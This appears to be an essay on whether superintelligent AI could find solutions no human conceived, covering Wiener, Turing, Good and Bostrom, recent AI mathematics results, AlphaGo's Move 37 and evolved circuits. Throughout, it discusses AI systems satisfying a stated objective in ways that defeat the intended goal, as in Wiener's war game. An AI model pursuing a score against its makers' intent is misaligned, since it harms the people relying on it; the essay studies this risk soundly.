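# Whether superintelligent AI could find solutions humans never conceived, and the risks of unexpected solutions

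## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writers on the subject expect that if it arrives, it will be an artificial intelligence (AI). Such a system might find solutions that no person has thought of, which is a reason for both hope and fear. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early example of the fear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener argued, the machine may well produce a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

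### Terms

An agent's option space is the set of actions, plans or designs open to it, including those nobody has considered. In the war game, it contains every sequence of moves the rules allow, including many that the officers who wrote the rules never thought through. The stated objective, written U, is the goal or score that people give a system or train it on. The intended goal, written V, is what those people want. In the war game, U is the points total and V is the country's welfare.

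Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. As long as the bottles sell, U (output) and V (a profitable business) rise together, and the owner has no reason to distinguish them. When sales stop, the factory keeps making bottles, and the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

Search means going through possible answers and testing them against a criterion. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81). Picking numbers at random would also find it eventually. Neither method requires any idea beforehand of what the answer will look like. Optimisation is search in which each option gets a score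 rather than a pass or fail, and the aim is to find the option with the highest score.

In machine learning, the search is over possible versions of a program. The program is usually a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes them in small steps that improve the score. Engineers choose the score and the training material, but they do not write the resulting rules and often cannot work them out by examining the finished network.

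Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and changes to repeat highly rated behaviour more often. Turing described the principle in 1950 for what he called a child machine. A reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". Such a search ends when the behaviour meets the criterion, whether or not it would have pleased the teacher.

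A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train it, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. Search can therefore happen both during training and when the model writes out and compares several approaches to a problem.

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. The one above comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and allows for a few domains in which people still do better. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), reserves the word for a system that outperforms all humans on every cognitive problem. A reader's comment below the page objects that it shifts between discussing extremely powerful agents and systems of intermediate power, which are better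 than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that many of the difficulties arise with the intermediate systems. The objection is fair, and it affects how to state the claim, because a system can find a move its makers missed without being superintelligent. It only has to search better than they do in the domain at hand, which a superintelligent system would do in almost every domain.

### From Lovelace to Bostrom

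The oldest objection to the claim predates any working computer. In the 1830s and 1840s, Charles Babbage designed, but never completed, a general-purpose calculating machine called the Analytical Engine. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of it in French in 1842, and Ada Lovelace added her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator*, to the English version the next year. Turing quotes the remark that made her notes famous: the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If that holds for all machines, no machine can produce a solution that humans never conceived.

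Turing took the objection in its more testable form, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had not calculated what to expect or had calculated in a hurry and got it wrong. But he thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. Nobody does, so a machine that only works out consequences can still produce results that are new to its owner. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned a small program of his on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next.

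Turing was surprised by sums that people had not worked out but could have, given enough patience. This falls short of the modern claim, which is about solutions people could never have conceived. His remarks on learning machines go further. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

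By 1960 Wiener had a working example in IBM's programs for playing checkers (draughts). They scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility. A learning version stopped from time to time to review its past games, find the weights that best fitted the games won rather than those lost, and play on with them. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the end game. The programmer had chosen the factors, but the program set the weights from its own games. Wiener reported that people who played against such machines found originality in their tactics and strategy.

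Wiener worried mostly about time. He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand how any machine they build works, but that understanding may come too late if the machine acts faster than its operators can follow and they do not know when to turn it off. He compared their position to ataxia, in which the patient's muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because no information comes back from them.

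From this he concluded that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Bostrom later called such outcomes perverse instantiation, meaning that a goal is satisfied in a way that defeats the intention behind it.

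Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener within months, in the September 1960 *Science*. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, barring malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He held to this view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his later comments on another of Wiener's papers, he called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article.

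Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Wiener's war machine has no will of its own either. People give it the aim of scoring points, and its ruinous policy is what Samuel would call subsidiary, a consequence of that aim under the rules of the game. Samuel's reply is an argument against the idea of a machine that rebels. It is a weaker argument against the idea of a machine that carries out an instruction in a way the person who gave it never imagined, unless people can foresee what follows from their own instructions, an assumption Turing had called a fallacy.

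In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought this would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

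People now quote the idea in the form Good (1965) gave it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building it early. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design its successors, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

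In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asked whether intelligence would itself supply the right aim, which Good had hoped designers would provide. He treats intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and observes that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. This leads to his orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Two years later, his book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public. In a review, Brundage (2015) describes the book as surveying the possible paths to superintelligence, then the dangers, then strategies for meeting them.

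### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writings suggest an argument that none of them states in full.

1. People have considered only a small part of the option space.
2. A more capable searcher reaches options outside that part.
3. Some of those options would be of great benefit.
4. People write objectives and safeguards with the considered options in mind, so an option outside them can score well on U and do harm.
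5. People cannot reliably foresee or recognise such options.

The conclusion is that the benefit and the danger have the same source, namely a search that goes beyond what people have considered.

Let A be the whole option space and C the part that people have considered. Because A contains C, a perfect search of A finds an option that scores at least as high on U, the stated objective, as any option in C, and it may score much higher. Nothing guarantees that this option also scores as high on V. It may be a cure that nobody had imagined, or it may be the policy that wins Wiener's war game.

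The claim that people have considered only a small part of the options is the least disputed of the five, though it fails for simple problems such as tic-tac-toe, which players have explored completely. Wiener remarked that war and business, like chess and checkers, have no complete theory.

Lovelace and Samuel are the classic opponents of premise 2. A different objection is that even if machines can originate things, more searching may not always lead to better solutions. Arbital restricts its version of the claim to "rich" problems, in which more computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far. If a problem has only one good solution, and nearby candidates give no hint of where it is, an advanced agent may do no better than a person. It is an open question how many of the problems people care about are rich in this sense.

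Few people deny that some unconsidered options would be valuable. The dispute over premise 3 is about how much value they would bring and how soon. I. J. Good expected machines to take over every problem in science. But a newly designed drug must still be made and tested, and finding the design faster does not by itself speed up the clinical trial.

Some people object to premise 4 on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what its makers meant. Turing offers some support for this objection. He noted that rewards and punishments alone can convey no more information than their number allows, so he proposed giving a machine most of its orders in a language, through separate channels. People can state far more of V in sentences than in a score. Bostrom's thesis answers part of this objection, since a system might understand the intention perfectly and still have no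 motive to act on it. But the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not how often U and V differ in the systems people train.

Premise 5 makes two claims, one about foreseeing a solution and one about recognising it, and one can hold without the other. A solution may be hard to foresee but easy to recognise. Few people would guess 81, for example, but anyone can check it. An engineering plan or a treatment can't be checked as quickly, and Wiener's point about time applies to it. Foresight can also be partial. Bostrom argues that if designers succeed in giving an agent a particular goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent agent will pursue it more resourcefully. This is compatible with Vingean unpredictability, the inability to predict an agent's exact choices because it is smarter than the predictor.

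The benefit and the danger have a common source, but they could still be separated if premise 5 were false. People could then let the search run, review the results and discard the harmful options. If premise 5 is true, the obvious remedy is to confine the search to C, the options already considered, but that gives up all the benefit described in premise 3.

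## What counts as a solution nobody had thought of

"Nobody had thought of it" can mean that the person using the computer had not, that no one in history had, or that no one could have. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated the first two meanings in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that produces it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. If a pupil works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, her idea is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because people have known it for more than two thousand years.

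Only a historically new option lies outside C, the set of options that people have considered. Historical novelty is hard to establish because someone has to know or search everything people have written on the subject. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The model had actually found already-published solutions, and Weil took the post down, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future (2026).

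The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, describes Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. Its creators presented its idea of targeting a particular pathway in acute myeloid leukaemia as novel. The chemist Derek Lowe objected that researchers had already investigated the idea and that Co-Scientist's creators had not cited their work. AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that writes whole research papers, often labelled its own ideas as new when they were not. Such claims are weak evidence of novelty until specialists have looked for precedents.

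Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity stays within an established set of rules, which she called a conceptual space, and finds something there that nobody had found before. An example is Move 37, played by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which broke no rule of Go. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which required him to drop chemists' assumption that carbon atoms form open chains.

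These distinctions suggest four grades of solution, all of them new to history:

1. A known tool solves a problem on which nobody had tried it.
2. Ideas from distant fields combine to overturn a common belief.
3. A search finds an object that experts had assumed did not exist.
4. A solution needs concepts that people lack.

A new use for a known tool is mostly exploratory, and joining distant fields is combinational. The last two grades may be transformational, because people would have to drop an assumption or acquire a concept before they could reach the solution. The borders between these types are not sharp. Nobody has written down all the rules number theorists work by, so it can be hard to say whether a surprising proof follows the existing rules or changes them.

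### A known tool where nobody had tried it

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in the set divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each number *a* in such a set the weight 1/(*a* log *a*) and added up the weights. He proved in 1935 that the total stays below a fixed limit for every primitive set. Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, showed that the primes have the highest total.

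Erdős Problem #1196 concerns primitive sets in which every number is at least *x*. In the 1960s, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible total for such a set falls to 1 as *x* grows. The limit cannot be lower, because the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors form a primitive set whose total approaches 1 as *k* grows. The best general bound before 2026 was also Lichtman's, and heise online's *Creative solution* puts it about 40 percent above the conjectured limit.

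On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no graduate training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. AI Beat (2026) reports that the model returned a proof sketch after about eighty minutes.

The method uses a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present position. Here the positions are whole numbers, and each step divides the current number *n* by a prime or a power of a prime. The von Mangoldt function, which equals log *p* at every power of a prime *p* and 0 everywhere else, sets the probabilities. Its values at the divisors of *n* add up to log *n*, so dividing each value by log *n* gives probabilities that add up to 1. From 12, for example, the process moves to 6 with probability 0.28 (dividing by 2), to 4 with probability 0.44 (dividing by 3) and to 3 with probability 0.28 (dividing by 4).

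Every number on such a path divides all the numbers before it. No member of a primitive set divides another, so a path can visit the set at most once, and the probabilities of visiting its members add up to at most 1. With a suitable starting point, the probability of visiting a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). Adding these up over the set gives the conjectured limit.

Markov chains and the von Mangoldt function are both more than a century old. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that earlier researchers had mostly begun with the same standard steps, which GPT-5.4 Pro did not follow. He wrote in a forum comment, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, that the link between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes would be a contribution "well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem".

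Price's contribution was small. A user reproduced his prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by pr337h4m. Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and warned that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". He gave no mathematical hint beyond the problem itself. Price did not recognise that the result was unusual, and AI Beat credits Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, with noticing this and passing it on.

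Tao, Lichtman, Price, Barreto and four others then developed the method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). They use it to prove a second conjecture from the 1960s, give a short new proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and settle a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as a master theorem for the area. They write that the literature seems to have overlooked the method since Erdős's 1935 paper. This is good evidence of historical novelty because the group includes Lichtman, who had held the previous record. It is also evidence that people can overlook an option for ninety years even when all its parts are in textbooks.

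### Distant fields joined against a common belief

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A natural first attempt is a square grid with a spacing of 1, where each point inside the grid has four others at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains how Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. With a spacing of 1/5, each point inside the grid has twelve others at distance 1. Four are five steps away horizontally or vertically, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen.

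With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, but he could not prove it. The best proven upper limit, roughly *n*^1.333, is far above the number of pairs any grid achieves. Over eighty years, mathematicians applied graph theory and several branches of geometry to the problem, and most came to believe that Erdős was right.

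OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model built a grid in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. The grid uses algebraic integers instead of whole numbers. These are numbers such as √2 that solve certain equations with whole-number coefficients, and they allow more pairs of points to be the same distance apart. They come from algebraic number theory, a field far from the study of points and distances. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the number of such pairs in these arrangements grows at least as fast as *n*^1.014, whereas Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed exponent above 1.

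People were unlikely to find this by experiment, because every case they could draw or compute would have supported the wrong belief. Understanding AI shows an arrangement of 1,345 points, built in a similar way, that has 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid with only 1,296 points has 7,632. ScienceAlert reports that Sawin's version starts to have more unit distances than the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points.

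People probably also made less progress because they thought the conjecture was true, as the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussing a different AI proof with Scientific American, similarly said that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

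The model needed little help beyond the initial prompt. Mathematicians then checked, cleaned up and extended the proof, and Bloom wrote that people still play "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving" it. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. He added that many of the ideas the proof needed were already in the literature, and the mathematician Melissa Lee, writing in ScienceAlert, concludes that an expert with a few hints could probably have reached the same proof. This option was therefore not far outside C.

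### An algorithm that experts assumed did not exist

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that all the formula's conditions are met at once. Each condition names three variables and the value required of each, and it is met if at least one of them has its required value. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible choices, so 100 variables allow about 1.27 × 10^30, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

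Computer scientists found ways to avoid trying every choice. Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, helped design one of the best, which needs roughly 1.31^*n* steps for *n* variables instead of 2^*n*. For 100 variables that is about 500 billion. The growth is still exponential, because each new variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 1999 Paturi and his colleague Russell Impagliazzo proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that no algorithm can get this factor below some number greater than 1 on the hardest formulas. A subexponential algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, would refute ETH. An algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps, for instance, would need about a thousand for 100 variables.

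On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI dates its model's discovery to 16 October. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes the result as a deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) that counts all the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so it would not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

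The algorithm would also be useless in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, writes that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. As with the unit distances, no experiment could have suggested this result.

Both companies published a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, notes that OpenAI's formal version proves a slightly weaker time limit than its paper claims, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co reports that the three warned against taking their involvement as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a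 conference. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the outcome as open. Until the reviewers report, the result is a machine-checked claim, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much company staff contributed to it.

If the claim holds, it may belong in a higher grade than the unit distance result. Both produced an object that most experts thought impossible, but hundreds of papers had also taken the ETH as a premise, proving results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem cannot be solved faster than a certain speed". According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look. The reasoning in such papers would remain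 valid, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the other problems are hard. In Boden's terms, the hypothesis had worked as a rule of the space, because researchers used it to decide which algorithms were not worth looking for.

An object that "experts assumed did not exist" may be one that a minority expected to find. In an interview in The Standard (2026), Williams said that he had long doubted the hypothesis in public and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less pleased, because he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process, which he thinks is often more valuable than the solution.

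### Is it only recombination?

Critics of such results often say that AI systems rearrange what people already know. Understanding AI wrote that the unit distance proof cleverly applied existing ideas from several subfields but "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, agreed, telling Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and had simply executed like an amazing mathematician. Critics could say the same of the primitive-sets proof.

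Jedlička thinks that AI results in mathematics and science up to mid-2026 refute the claim that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and so produce nothing really new. He argues that these results meet the ordinary standards of novelty that people apply to each other's work. He accepts a weaker objection, that AI systems had solved well-defined problems within established frameworks but had made no discovery that changed how scientists understand their subject.

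One reply to both forms is that much human discovery is also recombination. Charles Darwin combined Thomas Malthus's account of population growth with what breeders knew about selection. The same happens when people and machines work together. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as saying that he started the model Claude on combining two quite different ideas before it outpaced him.

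The reply is correct, but it shows only that recombination can be valuable. The argument about unconsidered options depends on how many combinations there are. A field with 1,000 known techniques has about 500,000 pairs of them, 166 million sets of three and 8 trillion sets of five. Most of these are useless, and people have tried very few. A system that only recombined known techniques could therefore search outside C for a very long time. The same holds for harmful options. A safeguard that covers each of two known techniques separately may fail against the two together, and the person who wrote it will be just as surprised as if the techniques had been new.

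In mathematics, the term "recombination" can also be too broad. Every formal proof, by a person or a machine, combines axioms and rules of inference that were there at the start. If that counts as mere recombination, the objection applies to every theorem, including those proved by people. It has force only if it means that AI systems do not form new concepts, such as Kekulé's ring or the group in algebra, that let people see many problems differently.

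Even this narrower version may be out of date, because *Quo Vadis?* predates the announcements of autumn 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers a further set of claims from 23 and 24 November. They include an exact answer to how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size, and a method that needs fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm in signal processing for over sixty years. According to the site, many of the new results come from one shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The site infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems, which would be close to what Boden meant by transformation. But the inference is a journalist's. The main claims have Lean proofs, which a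 computer can check for correctness, but there is no public record of a thorough review by mathematicians, and people would have to try using the framework to find out whether it is a new way of thinking.

In principle, search can also go beyond an existing framework. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out in 2006 that Boden's transformational creativity can be treated as exploration of a different space, whose points are sets of rules. A system that can propose and test new definitions is searching that space. The space is much larger, and the faults of a poor definition may take years to appear, so a system that is good at finding proofs may still fail to find good concepts.

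In the November papers, OpenAI's model reached its result about matrices partly by using a lower limit on the size of circuits that can detect a repeated item in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed this step while reading the long preprint. If correct, the step answers a question open since the early 1970s, but specialists have yet to confirm it. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had seen its importance. If the step is confirmed, a major theorem will have been public before any person is known to have recognised it.

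### Ideas that need concepts people lack

People may lack a concept because they haven't acquired it yet, as medieval physicians lacked the concept of a gene, or because they are unable to acquire it at all. The first case is common, and it can delay the acceptance of a published discovery. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which Jedlička mentions, appeared in 1866 and had little influence until 1900. Jedlička expects that some AI discoveries may likewise look implausible, or like language model errors, because they don't fit current frameworks. But biologists did eventually learn Mendel's ideas. The fourth grade is most interesting if there are ideas that people could never learn.

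The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989) that some ideas may well be beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some things that people can. Human minds also evolved, with their own strengths and gaps, so McGinn saw no reason to expect them to be able to grasp everything. He suggested that they are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, though that property would be as natural as any other and a different kind of mind might find it simple. If he is right, a machine that forms concepts differently could have a solution that no explanation would enable a person to understand.

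Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand the questions of physics, let alone the answers. People can at least ask the questions whose answers are supposedly beyond them, and can use language to build new concepts out of old ones. This weakens McGinn's analogy but does not refute his conclusion, because there may be questions people cannot ask, and people may be unable to follow the answers to some questions they can ask.

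The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He argues, among other things, that putting part of the world forever beyond human explanation means treating it as supernatural. McGinn can answer that something closed to people may still have an ordinary explanation that another mind can grasp.

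Deutsch's other argument comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is computation, no mind can have a kind of thought that people can't. Minds differ only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with paper and machines.

Much depends on how large the differences in speed and memory are. A modern AI chip performs around 10^15 arithmetic steps per second. A person doing the same steps by hand, at one per second, would need more than 30 million years. Finishing them would not by itself bring understanding, just as a clerk can follow the rules of a calculation without knowing what it is for. Universality guarantees that a person could carry out the process, but Deutsch's conclusion also requires that the person can understand why it works.

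Deutsch can reply that explanations are much shorter than the computations behind them. Often they are, but mathematics limits how far this reply goes. In any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, no program can calculate, from a theorem's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So some fairly short theorems have no proof in the system that a person could read in a lifetime. Stronger axioms can sometimes shorten such proofs enormously, and in practice a good new concept often does the same. This supports Deutsch's reply, provided that someone finds the concept and people can learn it.

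The best recent test of these limits is another result that OpenAI announced on 26 October, a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the formal version in Lean corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

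The proof probably isn't a solution beyond human concepts, though it could pass for one. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that with ten Balabans the work "would have been done by the 1990s". By his account, the programme was short of labour. A specialist who mastered ten pages a day would finish the proof's 1,147 pages in about four months.

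There is no confirmed example of the fourth grade. One would be hard to confirm, because anyone who could explain the missing concept would show that people can grasp it. The Yang–Mills case fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's. But at the same pace, a proof a thousand times longer would take that specialist more than 300 years. A team could divide up the pages, but then no member would understand the whole proof. Whether Deutsch or McGinn is right, people who must decide within a year whether to rely on such a solution would have to do so without fully understanding it.

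## How machine search reaches options people overlook

Most of the solutions described so far used ideas that people already had or could have learned. One reason nobody found them earlier is the number of possible options. A design with thirty yes-or-no choices has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible versions, so a team that reviews a thousand of them has seen about one in a million.

If a design involves thirty yes-or-no choices, a computer that tests a million designs per second could try every combination in eighteen minutes. With sixty choices it would need more than 36,000 years, and many real problems involve far more than sixty. Machines therefore need guided search, in which the results of earlier tests determine what to test next.

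How much guidance helps depends on how the choices interact. If each choice raises or lowers the score independently, a searcher can start from any design, flip the choices one at a time and keep the changes that help. This finds the best of the billion designs in 31 tests. If the choices interact only within six groups of five, trying every combination inside each group takes at most 192 tests. But if only one design works and all the others fail equally badly, the problem is not "rich" in Arbital's sense, and the searcher will test about half of the designs on average.

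Counting designs also understates how many people can consider, because engineers rarely review designs one by one. They rule out whole classes for a single reason, and settling just one of the thirty choices rules out 537 million designs at once. This is efficient when the reason is sound, but if it is wrong, or right only most of the time, nobody looks at the exceptions. A search that doesn't start from the same reason may find them.

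### Self-play and Move 37

In self-play, a reinforcement learning system improves by playing against versions of itself. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built from two neural networks and a search program. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network predicts the winner from a given position. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then played against itself thousands of times.

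During a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations before each move. In the version that its makers described in *Nature* in 2016, it chose which move to simulate next by comparing this sum for every legal move:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that began with the move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). P is the probability of the move according to a policy network trained on human games. N is the number of simulations from the position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant set to 5.

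The second term favours moves that people would probably play, and it shrinks as AlphaGo simulates them. For an unlikely move, the term starts very small but grows for as long as the move remains untried. If P is one in ten thousand, the term reaches 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. The search therefore starts with moves that people would probably play, but human habit affects it less as results come in.

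AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the project, says that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, includes his account. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would choose the move. As Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, AlphaGo must have estimated the move's value as very high to overcome such a low probability.

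When AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, about 325 points on the board were empty, so a person choosing at random would have picked the same point about once in 325 tries. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves estimated that a human player was some thirty times less likely than that to choose it. By that estimate, human training made people less likely to find the move in this position than if they had chosen at random.

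AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any human games. Silver recalls that during its 40 days of training it discovered human joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. It later replaced some of them with sequences nobody knew, which professionals now study. Silver describes the process as millions of very small discoveries, each built on the ones before.

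AlphaGo Zero found the human joseki (standard corner sequences in Go), used them, and then did better without some of them. This suggests that some of the sequences developed over centuries of human play were good but not the best available. If AlphaGo Zero had never found the human joseki, its own might have reflected only a difference in style. The sequences that are best for a player as strong as AlphaGo Zero may be worth less to a person if they depend on exact follow-up moves.

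### Evolution on a chip

An evolutionary search starts with random candidates, scores them, and creates the next generation by mixing and randomly changing the better ones. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used this method to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was meant to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

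The task would be easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, where each cell performs a simple logic function and connects to its neighbours. A cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit, so there were about 10^542 possible designs.

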